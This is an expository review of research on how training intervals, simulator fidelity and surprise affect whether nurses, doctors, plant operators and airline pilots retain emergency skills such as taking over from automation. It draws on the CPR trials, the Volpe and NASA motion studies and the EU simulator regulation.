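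Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 American nursing students to four CPR sessions at daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly intervals. *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) followed these students for another year. At the start of the fourth session, students who had trained daily or weekly gave better chest compressions than the rest. After a further three or six months without practice, the daily and weekly groups had got worse while the monthly and quarterly groups had held steady, so all four were about level.

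This is weaker evidence than it seems that spaced practice slows forgetting. At the start of the fourth session, the daily students had last practised the day before and the quarterly students three months before. The quarterly students had already had time to forget, so they had less skill left to lose. Oermann and her colleagues recommend a compromise, with the first sessions days apart and later ones months apart.

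It is also unclear whether spacing out practice helps people retain steering and similar control skills. *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks* (Wijlens, Zaal and Pool, 2020) notes that earlier research had found no evidence that it does.

Overlearning also changes the interval. Once a trainee reaches the top of the scale, further practice cannot raise P0, but it may raise k. A proficiency check can give the same pass to a pilot who got the manoeuvre right for the first time that afternoon and to one who has done it correctly for years, although they need different intervals.

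### Monthly, quarterly or yearly practice

The clearest experiment on practice intervals comes from hospitals. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned nurses to practise CPR on a manikin every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. Each session had at most three two-minute attempts, with coaching and visual feedback. After a year, the researchers tested all 167 nurses. To meet the standard, over two minutes at least 90 percent of their compressions had to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, and they had to let the chest rise fully each time.

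In the monthly group, 58 percent met the standard, compared with 26 percent in the three-month group, 21 percent in the six-month group and 15 percent in the yearly group. Practising every three months instead of once a year raised the pass rate by 11 percentage points, and practising every month raised it by another 32.

The monthly group had practised more in total by then, as well as more recently, so the trial cannot separate the effect of short gaps from the effect of extra practice. When a regulator shortens the interval, operators get both shorter gaps and more practice, but the trial does not show whether an airline could do as well with the same total practice in fewer, longer sessions.

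In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) trained medical students at three-month or six-month intervals, found no difference, and suggested that six months may be enough. Average overall performance was about 96 percent at three months and 95 percent at six, compared with 86 percent at the start.

The two trials' results conflict less than their conclusions. Anderson's three-month and six-month groups also performed similarly, but few people in either group met the standard. Silva and colleagues compared average scores, which for compression depth alone were 83 and 75 percent, so many of their students would probably have failed Anderson's test. Whether six months is enough depends largely on the minimum performance required.

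CPR, like a takeover, is rare and urgent, but a nurse doing compressions repeats one movement and does not have to find out what has failed. Pilots also use some of their takeover skills in daily work. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a pilot should practise, but they show that a year between sessions can be much too long, even for a simple skill that professionals know is important.

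### Anaesthetists after a year

Some emergency skills seem to last much longer. In one experiment, 38 qualified anaesthetists had to perform a cricothyroidotomy, which opens an airway through the front of the neck, on a simulated patient they could neither intubate nor ventilate. After a first attempt, each had a debriefing and a teaching session, then tried again. The researchers randomly assigned them to return after six or twelve months, with no further teaching in between.

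Both groups still did better than before the teaching, and the longer wait made no significant difference. Experts who rated the videos gave the twelve-month group an average checklist score of 8.9 and the six-month group 8.0. The procedure took the twelve-month group 107 seconds and the six-month group 103.

*Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation*, a trial with trainee anaesthetists, suggests that this long retention may be due to the task's complexity and the doctors' expertise. Expertise is the more plausible explanation, because procedures with more steps are usually forgotten faster. The trainees in that trial were beginners at resuscitating newborns, and those who had a refresher after three months retained more at six months.

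Qualified anaesthetists are a better match for airline captains than nursing students are, because they have years of related experience and the emergency requires a decision as well as a manual skill. But they faced the same scenario three times, so by the third they could probably guess what was coming. Performing better than before the training also doesn't prove that someone performs well enough to be safe. With 38 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between six and twelve months.

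A larger study of the same procedure, Turner (2023), found some loss of skill, according to the review *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*. The 69 trainee emergency doctors in the study needed six attempts on a model to reach their best level. A year later, their first attempt was slightly worse than their previous best, but they needed fewer repetitions to match and exceed it. A short yearly refresher would be enough to restore this skill, although a doctor who had to perform the procedure just before the refresher would do it slightly worse.

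### Three ways to refresh a plant start-up

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2019) compared what people did in the refresher and kept the timing fixed, whereas the experiments so far compare when people practise. The 240 participants, all engineering students, learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes. They also had to monitor a tank level. Starting a plant is a typical infrequent task for operators who otherwise watch the automation run it.

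Training lasted two hours. A week later, the students had one of three refreshers or none, and a week after that they had to start the plant without help. The practice group did four start-ups with the manual available. The skill-test group had a single attempt, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them. The "symbolic rehearsal" group worked through exercises about the procedure, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without operating the plant.

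Frank and Kluge ran the experiment with three versions of the task. In one, the order of steps was fixed. In another, the last steps depended on the heaters' temperature. In the third, the students had to run two sequences in parallel. The table gives the average number of mistakes on the final test as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

| Version of the task | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
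|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 26 | 39 | 42 | 53 |
| Steps depend on conditions | 35 | 60 | 60 | 67 |
| Two sequences in parallel | 35 | 48 | 43 | 64 |

At the end of training, the groups had averaged between 11 and 27 percent. Those averages used each student's best attempt out of four, while the final test counted only the first attempt, so the comparison exaggerates the loss. Even so, two weeks without a refresher clearly made performance much worse.

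When Frank and Kluge pooled the three versions, students who had a refresher did better than those who had none, and practice worked better than the skill test. The skill test was no better than rehearsal at preventing mistakes. In the version with changing conditions, however, students who had rehearsed knew the steps on paper but were too slow to carry them out. They used nearly all the time allowed and produced less than one litre of purified gas on average, compared with 160 litres after a skill test.

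Frank and Kluge concluded that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. Their data support practice more strongly, although the practice group had four attempts and the test group only one. A proficiency check in recurrent training is much like their skill test, with one unaided attempt under pressure. An operator who attends only checks therefore probably keeps some of the skill, but less than one who also has time to repeat the task.

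The experiment used the right kind of task to model takeover, but the students were novices, the gaps lasted only a week, and nothing in the plant had failed. Frank and Kluge warn against applying the results to gaps of months or years. In *What should I do now?*, a study closer to working conditions, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians short virtual-reality refreshers for emergencies, and the trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. Experience may also affect which refresher works best. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a 2022 review by Marina Klostermann and colleagues found that less experienced employees gain more from hands-on exercises than from purely mental repetition.

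### The closest thing to a flying trial

No known trial has randomly assigned pilots, reactor operators or drivers to different intervals between takeover exercises. The closest is an experiment by Wijlens and colleagues, which used novices because real pilots could not stop flying for six months.

The 38 participants, almost all students, used a sidestick in a simulator without motion to keep a moving horizon line aligned with a fixed aircraft symbol in roll and pitch. The simulated aircraft was an airliner close to a stall at 41,000 feet, which made it hard to control. The participants did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. The researchers then divided them into three groups of similar ability. One group came back once, after six months. Another came back after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six.

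On their first return, all three groups flew less accurately than at the end of training, with average error up by about 15 percent in pitch and a third in roll. The loss did not differ significantly between those who had been away for two, three or six months. This suggests that skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly, as in a power law, but a dozen people per group is too few to establish the shape of the curve. Wijlens and colleagues thought pitch control had lasted better because the students had overlearned it, but roll errors were also harder to see on the display.

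The early return sessions served as refreshers of only five runs each. Five runs were enough to restore people's old accuracy after two months, but not after three. At six months, however, the group that had practised at three months did worst, and the group with no refreshers did about as well as the group with two. None of these differences was significant. The students also relearned faster than they had first learned.

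An airline could test the interval without grounding anyone. Among pilots who already meet the legal minimum, it could give a random half extra sessions on a particular failure, and later present all of them with that failure unannounced. The result would apply only to that failure and that airline's pilots, but it would be direct evidence about pilots the rules cover.

### Short sessions often or long ones rarely

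In resuscitation training, short, frequent sessions have generally worked better. A review of retraining in paediatric resuscitation, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found that studies with monthly or more frequent sessions generally reported better skills, while those with rarer sessions had mixed or disappointing results. Sessions lasted from two minutes to three and a half hours, and even two minutes a month could help. However, frequent sessions cost more and can lead many people to drop out, according to the review. It also found no direct link to patient outcomes.

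A nurse can practise on a manikin in the ward, but an airline pilot has to travel to a full flight simulator, which makes two-minute sessions impractical. Long sessions are also better for rehearsing a whole emergency, from the first alarm to the landing. Short sessions suit parts of the task that people can practise on simpler equipment or on paper, such as recalling the first steps of a procedure.

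Even with long, regular sessions, an operator can go a long time without practising a particular task. Suppose an airline trains its pilots every six months and has 24 emergencies to cover, but each session has room for only eight. Each pilot then practises any given emergency once every 18 months. The copilots of flight 447 had regular simulator sessions, yet neither had practised a stall for years.

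### A schedule for each person

If people forget at different rates, the obvious remedy is to give them different practice intervals. At a 2021 workshop, airline training managers agreed that experienced pilots who had been away for more than six months still handled the aircraft well enough to pass their checks. Halldale's report of the discussion, *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay*, adds that a first officer with only a few months on the line would need several sessions to get back to standard. Both claims are professional opinion and are not supported by figures.

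Oermann and colleagues tested individual scheduling in the second stage of their trial with nursing students. They randomly assigned students to a refresher every three months, every six months, or at intervals set by a program called the Predictive Performance Optimizer. The program fitted a curve of learning and forgetting to each student's scores and scheduled the next session for the day the student's compression score was predicted to fall to 75 out of 100, the pass mark. This method applies the interval formula with a separate rate of decay for each person and a more elaborate curve. Students who were not yet reliably above 75 came back after a week. No student waited longer than six months or had more than ten sessions.

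After a year, the students with individual schedules gave compressions as well as the three-month group did and better than the six-month group. They averaged 3.3 sessions, compared with four in the three-month group. About half of them needed two, while 14 percent needed five or more. Their scores also varied less than those of either fixed group. This matters more for safety than the average does, because it means fewer people had slipped below the pass mark.

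Only 225 of the 475 students completed the year, mostly because the others graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and three of the five researchers are named as inventors on the program's patents. The schedule also did not depend on how well students ventilated the patient, a skill they learned more slowly and performed less consistently. A student with excellent compressions but poor ventilation could therefore wait six months for the next session.

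Pilots would face the same problem on a larger scale, since a takeover involves many skills that fade at different rates. The program needs objective, finely graded scores. A pass in a proficiency check is too coarse, and if the pilot has prepared for the check, it isn't a fair measure of the first attempt. An unbriefed exercise at the start of each session, like the one Gillen used, would give better data. That could work for a raw-data approach, which a simulator can score and a pilot can repeat several times a year, but a fault that the same pilot meets once every few years would yield too few scores to estimate how fast that pilot forgets.

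## Physical fidelity: how closely the simulator must match the machine

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real machine. In a flight simulator, it covers the controls and the forces the pilot feels in them, the displays, the view outside, the motion of the cockpit, and the software model of how the aircraft and its systems behave. A simulator can be accurate in some of these and crude in others. The A330 simulator in which the crew of flight 447 practised probably had a very accurate cockpit, but their airspeed exercise left out the alarms that occurred in the real event.

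Fidelity also affects how often people can practise, because a simpler device costs less and might be kept at the airline's home base. It therefore helps to know which parts of the machine a simulator must reproduce for each task.

Higher fidelity does not necessarily improve learning. Someone memorising the order of the switches in a procedure needs the switches in the right places, but gains nothing from a moving cockpit. Somerville, Lynar and colleagues note in *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation* (2026) that even basic cockpit mock-ups are effective for training. An extra cue can also hinder trainees if they come to depend on it and the real aircraft does not provide it.

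### Measuring transfer

Transfer of training is the effect that practice in one setting has on performance in another. In the simplest experiment, one group learns a task only in the real machine, while another practises in the simulator first. The researchers then count how many attempts each group needs in the real machine to reach the standard. Suppose that people without simulator practice need 10 attempts, and people who have had 5 attempts in the simulator need 6. There are two common ways to express the saving:

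percentage transfer = (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40 percent

transfer effectiveness ratio = (10 − 6) ÷ 5 = 0.8

The percentage is the share of real-machine training that the simulator replaced, and the ratio is the number of real-machine attempts saved per simulator attempt. Here the ratio was 0.8, so the simulator saves money if an attempt in it costs less than 80 percent of an attempt in the real machine.

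The two measures can move in opposite directions. If another 5 simulator attempts reduce the real attempts needed from 6 to 5, percentage transfer rises to 50 percent, but the ratio falls to 0.5. The 5 added attempts saved only one real attempt, so on their own they had a ratio of 0.2.

Transfer is negative when simulator practice makes people worse at the real task. If the simulator group needed 12 attempts and the group without simulator practice needed 10, percentage transfer would be −20 percent and the ratio −0.4. This can happen when a habit that works in the simulator is wrong in the real machine. It is the main reason to worry about inaccurate simulators, because learning the wrong response could cause an accident as well as waste training time.

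Neither measure suits emergency takeovers, because no airline will let its pilots stall a real airliner repeatedly until they recover correctly. Researchers usually compare the groups' performance in a final test instead and express the difference in standard deviations, as Arthur and colleagues did for skill decay.

### Why simulators move, and what they cannot reproduce

Most full flight simulators stand on a hexapod, a platform on six legs that lengthen and shorten to move the cockpit in every direction. The legs soon reach their limits, whereas an aircraft can keep turning or accelerating for minutes. The platform therefore reproduces only the start of a movement, then returns towards the centre, ideally too slowly for the pilot to notice. It can also tilt the cockpit so that the pilot feels gravity as a steady acceleration. AVweb's *Simulator Training* points out that even the best simulators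 weaken the real motion and add some false motion.

In *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (2011), Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman distinguish manoeuvre motion, which results from the pilot's own control inputs, from disturbance motion, which has another cause, such as a gust or a failed engine. Disturbances are the main argument for simulators that move, because the inner ear can detect a sudden swing even when the pilot isn't looking at the instruments or out of the window.

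The inner ear is unreliable over longer periods. It stops responding to a steady turn, so when the pilot levels the wings, the aircraft seems to be turning the other way. Pilots therefore learn to trust their instruments over their bodily sensations. A hexapod simulator cannot sustain the forces that cause such illusions, so pilots cannot use it to practise ignoring them.

A wide, detailed outside view can also make people feel they are moving when they are not. In a Dutch experiment that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe, pilots landing a simulated airliner in a crosswind reported some physical motion in 86 percent of the runs that had no sideways or rolling motion. AVweb cites a 1976 experiment in which researchers randomly reversed the direction of the simulator's banking motion. None of the participants noticed anything unusual, even when asked.

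Pilots nevertheless prefer simulators that move, according to O'Malley and Shedden's (2016) summary of earlier research. In 2007 the Air Line Pilots Association, an American pilots' union, opposed any use of motionless devices for recurrent training or checking. It reasoned that pilots would adapt to the lack of motion, so their performance in the simulator would not prove that they could fly the real aircraft. The Regional Airline Association replied in 2008 that motion adds 25 percent to the cost of renting a simulator, and that cheaper devices would give pilots more access to training. Both organisations had interests at stake, but their claims can be tested.

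### De Winter's synthesis of the experiments

The most comprehensive analysis of motion, a 2012 meta-analysis by de Winter, Dodou and Mulder, combined 24 experiments. The table gives the average benefit of training with motion, as Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reported it from the in-press version.

| Type of experiment | Benefit of motion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
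| Ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes | 0.07 |
| Disturbances in aeroplanes | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Final test in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Final test in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |

Simulator motion apparently helps people learn to correct disturbances and to control helicopters, which are less stable than aeroplanes. It had no measurable effect on experienced pilots, even though experiments with them tended to use disturbances, so the large benefit in learning to correct disturbances probably comes mostly from beginners.

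These averages combine experiments that used old and new technology. Some date from the 1960s and only four from 1998 or later, so many participants had a much poorer outside view than a modern simulator provides. Motion has more to contribute when the view is poor.

De Winter and his colleagues also made an exception that matters for takeovers. According to AVweb, they pointed out that even expert pilots may have little experience of some kinds of flying that automation normally does, so motion could help them too when they learn to handle disturbances by hand. They had not tested this, but it is plausible, because a veteran captain who has never hand-flown an airliner at high altitude is in some ways a beginner at it.

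### Four studies of airline pilots

The most direct evidence on airline pilots comes from four studies that the US transport department's Volpe Center did for the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bürki-Cohen took part in all four. In the first three, one group trained in a full flight simulator with the motion on and another trained in the same simulator with it off. Both groups then flew the same tasks with the motion on, as a substitute for the real aircraft. The researchers kept the purpose of the experiment secret and chose tasks in which motion ought to help, such as an engine failure during take-off, which swings the nose to one side until the pilot stops it with the rudder pedals.

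In the first study, regional airline captains flew a twin-engined turboprop simulator, and motion made very little practical difference. But the simulator reproduced sideways acceleration only weakly, which may be an important cue when an engine fails. For the second study, NASA engineers helped retune a Boeing 747-400 simulator to give stronger sideways acceleration, and 40 pilots of that aircraft took part.

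During training, the 747 pilots who had motion pressed the pedal about 0.3 seconds sooner in one of the engine failures than those who did not. This advantage disappeared in the final test, when the other group had motion for the first time and reacted just as quickly. Evidently, they did not need to practise with motion to use it. Some results favoured the pilots who had trained without motion. On a landing approach with one engine out, they kept 0.19 dots closer to the radio beam, the only difference on landing that an expert thought might matter in operation.

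*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* (Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2005) reports the third study, which used 49 newly hired pilots in a Boeing 717 simulator because experienced pilots already know how their aircraft moves. The pilots who trained with motion held their airspeed better, and still did in the final test, but the results mostly confirmed those of the earlier studies.

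In the fourth study, pilots with little experience trained either in a full flight simulator or in a device without a moving platform. The device's seats moved slightly up and down, and loudspeakers under the floor made it vibrate. When both groups then flew the full flight simulator, the few differences from training mostly disappeared. The small cues from the seat and floor seemed enough to alert pilots to an engine failure.

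Bürki-Cohen and colleagues concluded that hexapod motion gives airline pilots no benefit of practical importance. This is reasonable for ordinary engine failures, across several types of aircraft and levels of experience. The occasional advantage for pilots without motion is less certain. The researchers recorded nearly 80 measures, of which about four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance even if motion had no effect. The union's objection about adaptability also has some merit. The pilots had just practised the same manoeuvres when they took the final test, so the studies do not show how quickly an unprepared pilot would adapt.

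### The NASA experiment

Perhaps motion made so little difference because ordinary training simulators provide little of it. In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung tested this in the world's largest flight simulator, which can provide about ten times as much motion as a typical training simulator. The participants were 61 private and commercial pilots who had never flown an airliner. One group trained without motion, a second with the motion of a small hexapod, a third with the motion of a large hexapod, and a fourth with the simulator's full motion. Each pilot had three to six attempts at each of four tasks, and then a single test with full motion.

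On three of the tasks, more motion in training did not lead to better performance in the test, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the landing task, the average touchdown was outside the target zone for pilots trained on the small hexapod, but inside it for those trained with no motion or full motion. When an engine failed on take-off, pilots trained without motion took an average of 1.58 seconds to press the pedal, compared with 2.05 seconds for those trained with full motion.

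The second Volpe study had found a similar delay in one of its tasks, which Bürki-Cohen and colleagues attributed to fatigue. That explanation now looks weaker because the delay recurred in an experiment that varied the order of the tasks. Zaal and colleagues suggested that pilots who train without motion learn to make better use of the displays and the outside view, and keep this advantage when motion is added.

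The third task was recovery from an upset, in which an aircraft ends up at an extreme angle. Pilots took control with the aircraft banked 120 degrees and its nose 20 degrees down. They had to roll the wings level and pull out of the dive without exceeding 2.5 g, the aircraft's structural limit. On average, pilots who had trained without motion stayed within the limit, while those who had trained on the small hexapod exceeded it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

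Many pilots had not mastered these tasks by the time of the test. During training, about half met the standard for the engine failure and the upset, and only 8 of 55 met it for the landing. The test may therefore have measured how well they coped with an unfamiliar aircraft as much as what they had learned from motion. The exception was the last task, a stall at 41,000 feet, for which 56 of 57 pilots met the standard.

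The pilots caused the stall by cutting the thrust, banking slightly and raising the nose until the aircraft began to sink. They then had to lower the nose, level the wings, add thrust and pull up gently, because pulling up too sharply would set off the stall warning again. In the test, the typical pilot triggered one further warning after training with no motion or the small hexapod, and none after training with the large hexapod or full motion. In direct comparisons, only the two hexapod groups differed by a statistically significant amount. Zaal and colleagues thought stronger pitching motion in training had taught pilots to steady the nose during the recovery.

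This is the best evidence that good motion helps in a takeover like the one on flight 447, and it also suggests that poorly simulated motion may be no better than none. The pilots were new to airliners and knew exactly when the stall was coming, so we can learn little from this evidence about the effect of surprise.

### Why a simulator is only a stand-in for an aircraft

The Volpe and NASA researchers used what they call quasi-transfer, in which the final test takes place in another simulator or in the same one with different settings. According to Zaal and colleagues, nobody had tested the value of motion by training pilots in simulators and then comparing them in a real airliner. This would be expensive, disrupt training and need many pilots, and some of the manoeuvres would be dangerous.

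Quasi-transfer studies can overstate the benefit of motion, because people who trained with it have already practised under the test conditions, while the others have to adjust to them. This may be why de Winter and colleagues found a benefit of 1.19 standard deviations when the test used the same motion as the training, but only 0.10 in real aircraft. The two figures come from different experiments, so other differences could also be responsible. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues use this gap to defend their own results, arguing that their design gave them the best chance of finding a benefit from motion and they still found little.

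Testing pilots in a simulator can also make motion look less useful. A hexapod cannot reproduce long, strong forces, so a test on one will not show whether pilots needed to experience those forces in training. The NASA simulator reduced this problem but could not remove it. A test in any simulator also leaves out the danger of a real emergency.

### Stalls, upsets and inaccurate flight models

A moving platform can only follow the movements that the software calculates. A simulator's flight model calculates the forces on the aircraft from factors such as speed, angle of attack and control positions. Manufacturers base the model largely on measurements from flight tests, which cover normal flying thoroughly but have seldom taken airliners deep into a stall. The model has to extrapolate beyond those measurements. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2011 that some manoeuvres lay outside the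 range in which training simulators had then been validated, and that a hexapod could not have produced the right motion even with better data. Flight 447 fell with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, far outside normal flight.

If the model simply extends the behaviour of normal flight to the stall, for example, the simulated aircraft will be too stable in roll. In normal flight, a dropping wing meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, which slows the roll. Near the stall, a steeper angle adds little lift and may reduce it, so the aircraft resists rolling less and can drop a wing suddenly. Pilots who train on the overly stable model will learn that a stall is easy to control, and may be unprepared for the first real one. Before Zaal and colleagues could use their airliner model for the stall task, they had to change how lift varied with angle of attack and how strongly the aircraft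 resisted rolling.

A pilot can practise the approach to a stall, up to the first warning, without leaving the region that the older models covered well. This practice may be enough for a pilot who reacts promptly, but not for a crew already in a full stall, as the crew of flight 447 was.

A simulator's overall grade is a poor guide to whether it can teach a particular emergency. In Europe, an airline may not use even a Level D simulator, the highest traditional grade, for upset training unless it has passed a special evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026), the simulator's certificate must state whether it is suitable for approaches to a stall or for full stalls. The FAA extended its simulator standards to cover full stalls and upsets in 2016.

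### Fourteen features in place of a single grade

The same regulation changes how Europe classifies simulators. It entered into force on 30 April 2026, but most of it applies only from 30 April 2028. Until now, a certificate has given a device a type and a level, such as "full flight simulator, Level D", and the rules have specified which type and level each kind of training needs. The new certificates will carry a "capability signature", which gives a fidelity level for each of 14 features.

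There are four levels. The highest is "specific", which for features that reproduce the aircraft itself means matching a particular type and variant. "Representative" features match an aircraft type, and "generic" features match only a group of similar aircraft. "None" means that the feature is missing or may not be relied on for training. The Commission also determined which signatures are equivalent to the old grades. The table compares three grades of full flight simulator with a level 2 flight training device, which reproduces the cockpit of a particular aircraft without a moving platform.

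| Feature | Level D | Level C | Level B | Flight training device, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit layout | specific | specific | specific | specific |
| Control forces and hardware | specific | specific | representative | representative |
| Operation of the flight controls | specific | specific | specific | specific |
| Aircraft systems | specific | specific | specific | specific |
| Handling on the ground | specific | specific | representative | none |
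| Handling close to the ground | specific | specific | representative | generic |
| Handling at height | specific | specific | representative | generic |
| Sound | specific | representative | generic | generic |
| Vibration | specific | representative | representative | none |
| Motion | specific | specific | representative | none |
| Outside view | specific | representative | generic | none |
| Navigation | specific | specific | specific | specific |
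| Atmosphere and weather | specific | specific | generic | none |
| Airports and terrain | specific | specific | generic | none |

The flight training device ranks far below Level D but equals it in cockpit layout, aircraft systems and navigation. Pilots need these features to practise procedures, navigate without the flight management computer, or work out which system has failed. An airline could therefore use a device without motion or an outside view to practise many of the thinking skills that seem to fade fastest. Reactor operators, who train in replica control rooms, also depend far more on displays and system behaviour than on motion.

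The Commission will allow an airline to use a device for a recurrent training exercise only if its features are accurate enough for pilots to develop or maintain the skill being trained. The airline must check this against the device's certificate and a detailed equipment list, and explain to pilots how the device differs from their aircraft. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* calls this method "task-to-tool" and describes it as optional. If a rule still names an old device grade, airlines may use any device with an equivalent signature.

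The regulation lets airlines and national authorities judge how much fidelity is "necessary" for most exercises, but it reserves some for full flight simulators, including stalls, upsets and wind shear in the tables for airliner qualifications and proficiency checks. The NASA results give some reason to insist on good motion for stalls. The evidence is weaker for an engine failure just after the point where it is too late to stop the take-off. Pilots must also take this test in a full flight simulator, but the Volpe studies tested this kind of failure repeatedly and found that training with motion brought little or no benefit. A regulator might still want the most realistic device for a test, since wrongly passing a pilot is more serious than an inefficient practice session.

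### Simpler devices and headsets

EASA (2026) called the new framework the most significant evolution of simulator qualification in Europe in decades. Much of the support for it comes from people who sell simulators. Philip Adrian, who heads the simulator manufacturer MPS and chaired the EASA rulemaking group that developed the idea, argued in Halldale's *Task to Tool* that airlines could stop buying capabilities they may never use. But Andrew Bell, who inspects simulators for the British aviation regulator, agreed that many fixed-base devices, which have no moving platform, can safely do more than the current rules allow. According to Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, at least ten national authorities had already approved recurrent training in fixed-base simulators with moving seats by 2010, and five of them also allowed checks.

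A moving seat may be unnecessary and may even make performance worse. *The Impact of Training Context on Performance in Simulator Based Aviation Training* reports an experiment on manoeuvres that included missile avoidance. A motion seat made no significant difference in 13 of 18 comparisons, worsened pilots' performance in four and improved it in one. A more detailed visual display improved performance on some part of every manoeuvre. Performance was measured in the simulator, so these results don't show which skills pilots would carry over to an aircraft.

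EASA's new standards also cover extended reality, which includes virtual-reality headsets that replace the whole view and systems that mix real and computer-generated images. A headset can provide an outside view in every direction without a projection dome. TJ Moser of Varjo, which makes headsets, told Halldale that headsets could make training in cockpit familiarisation, checklists and upset recovery more efficient. This is easy to believe for the first two but a much bolder claim for upset recovery, because a headset does not make the flight model more accurate or add the forces of the recovery, and the regulation still reserves this training for specially evaluated full flight simulators.

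In one of the larger headset experiments, Somerville and colleagues tested 106 university students in a laboratory course. The students had to fly a simulated light aircraft around a square, holding altitude and speed and turning at a steady rate. Sixty took the test on an ordinary computer screen without any practice. The other 46 practised with a headset, without instruction, before taking the same test. Those who had practised stayed within the limits for an average of 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the others, a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations.

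The experiment shows that practice with a headset is better than no practice, but not that the headset itself helped, because no group practised on an ordinary screen. Somerville and colleagues acknowledge that using the same controls and software in practice and in the test may have made the benefit larger than it would be in an aircraft. They also saw students leaning forward and moving their heads in odd ways, perhaps because the instruments were hard to read or the headset was uncomfortable. A pilot could carry such habits into a real cockpit.

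Earlier experiments with headsets produced results ranging from a loss of 1.67 standard deviations to a gain of 1.82. *Applications of extended reality in pilot flight simulator training* (Somerville, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) combined the usable results and found an average gain of 0.88, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 1.66. Fewer than a tenth of the articles reviewed contained the figures needed for the average. Most of this research concerns basic handling by beginners, so it offers little guidance on how experienced pilots should practise taking over from automation.

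Compact motion platforms might make headset trainers more realistic, but engineers still evaluate and tune them largely by subjective judgement, according to Englebert and Tillema's *Objectively Evaluating Short-Stroke Motion Systems in Helicopter Flight Simulation*. The NASA results with the small hexapod give reason to doubt that a little motion is always better than none.

The strongest argument for simpler devices may be that pilots could use them more often. If pilots could rehearse navigation failures and false instrument readings every month on a fixed-base device at their home base, as often as the most successful nurses in the CPR trial practised, the extra practice could easily outweigh the lack of motion. None of the motion experiments tested this, because they gave every group about the same amount of practice and varied only the equipment.

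## Surprise: whether training for a known emergency prepares people for an unexpected one

The pilots in the motion experiments knew which manoeuvre was coming, as pilots in recurrent training often do. For example, the instructor announces a stall, and the pilot stalls the simulator and recovers. On a real flight nobody announces the stall, so even a simulator that copies the aircraft perfectly can leave out part of the task. Psychological fidelity is the degree to which a simulated event produces the same attention, uncertainty, surprise and stress as the real one. A desktop exercise in which the trainee doesn't know what will fail or when can have more of it than a Level D simulator session in which the pilot knows the script.

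### Startle and surprise

People in aviation often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but they are different reactions. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang, that makes a person blink, tense up and have a faster heartbeat. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, which forces them to revise their understanding of the situation. Someone who expects a bang may still be startled by it, while a pilot who discovers that the autopilot has quietly failed to level off is surprised but not startled, because nothing sudden has happened.

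Startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10, and information processing for 30 to 60, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023). The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes, so one startle can hardly explain why they never recognised the stall. But startle can turn into acute stress if the threat persists, and surprise can last until the person finds an explanation that fits what is happening.

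Surprise also seems to be more common than startle. Diarra and colleagues cite an analysis of voluntary US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, which found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. Most surprises in the cockpit do not affect the outcome of the flight.

### What an announced stall measures

Pilots who recover correctly from stalls that an instructor announces may still mishandle one that comes without warning. *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, Kinney's 2018 thesis on unexpected events in flight, describes a 2014 experiment by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and three colleagues. At first, 73 percent of the pilots used the correct procedure for stalls at both high and low altitude, and the researchers trained them until all were proficient. The pilots then flew an approach that they expected to break off at 480 feet. At 2,100 feet, a strong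 tailwind stalled the aircraft, and only 22 percent of the pilots used the correct procedure.

To survive an unannounced stall, a pilot has to recognise it and then carry out the recovery. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(recognises the stall in time) × P(recovers correctly after recognising it)

Announcing the stall makes the pilot almost certain to recognise it, so a check of this kind measures only recovery. In an invented example, a pilot recognises 40 percent of unannounced stalls in time and recovers correctly from 95 percent of those, and so succeeds 38 percent of the time. If more frequent practice of the announced exercise raises the recovery rate to 99 percent, overall success rises to just under 40 percent. If the pilot instead learns to recognise 60 percent of stalls in time, overall success rises to 57 percent. More frequent sessions therefore help little if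 they leave out the weaker of the two skills.

The 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people, may have been a case of surprise disrupting a trained response. When the stall warning activated on the approach, the captain pulled back on the control column and increased power to only about 75 percent. He should have lowered the nose and applied full power, a recovery that pilots routinely practise. Kinney considers the pull consistent with an instinctive reaction to startle, but a pilot who mistook the warning for a sign of something else might have made the same movement.

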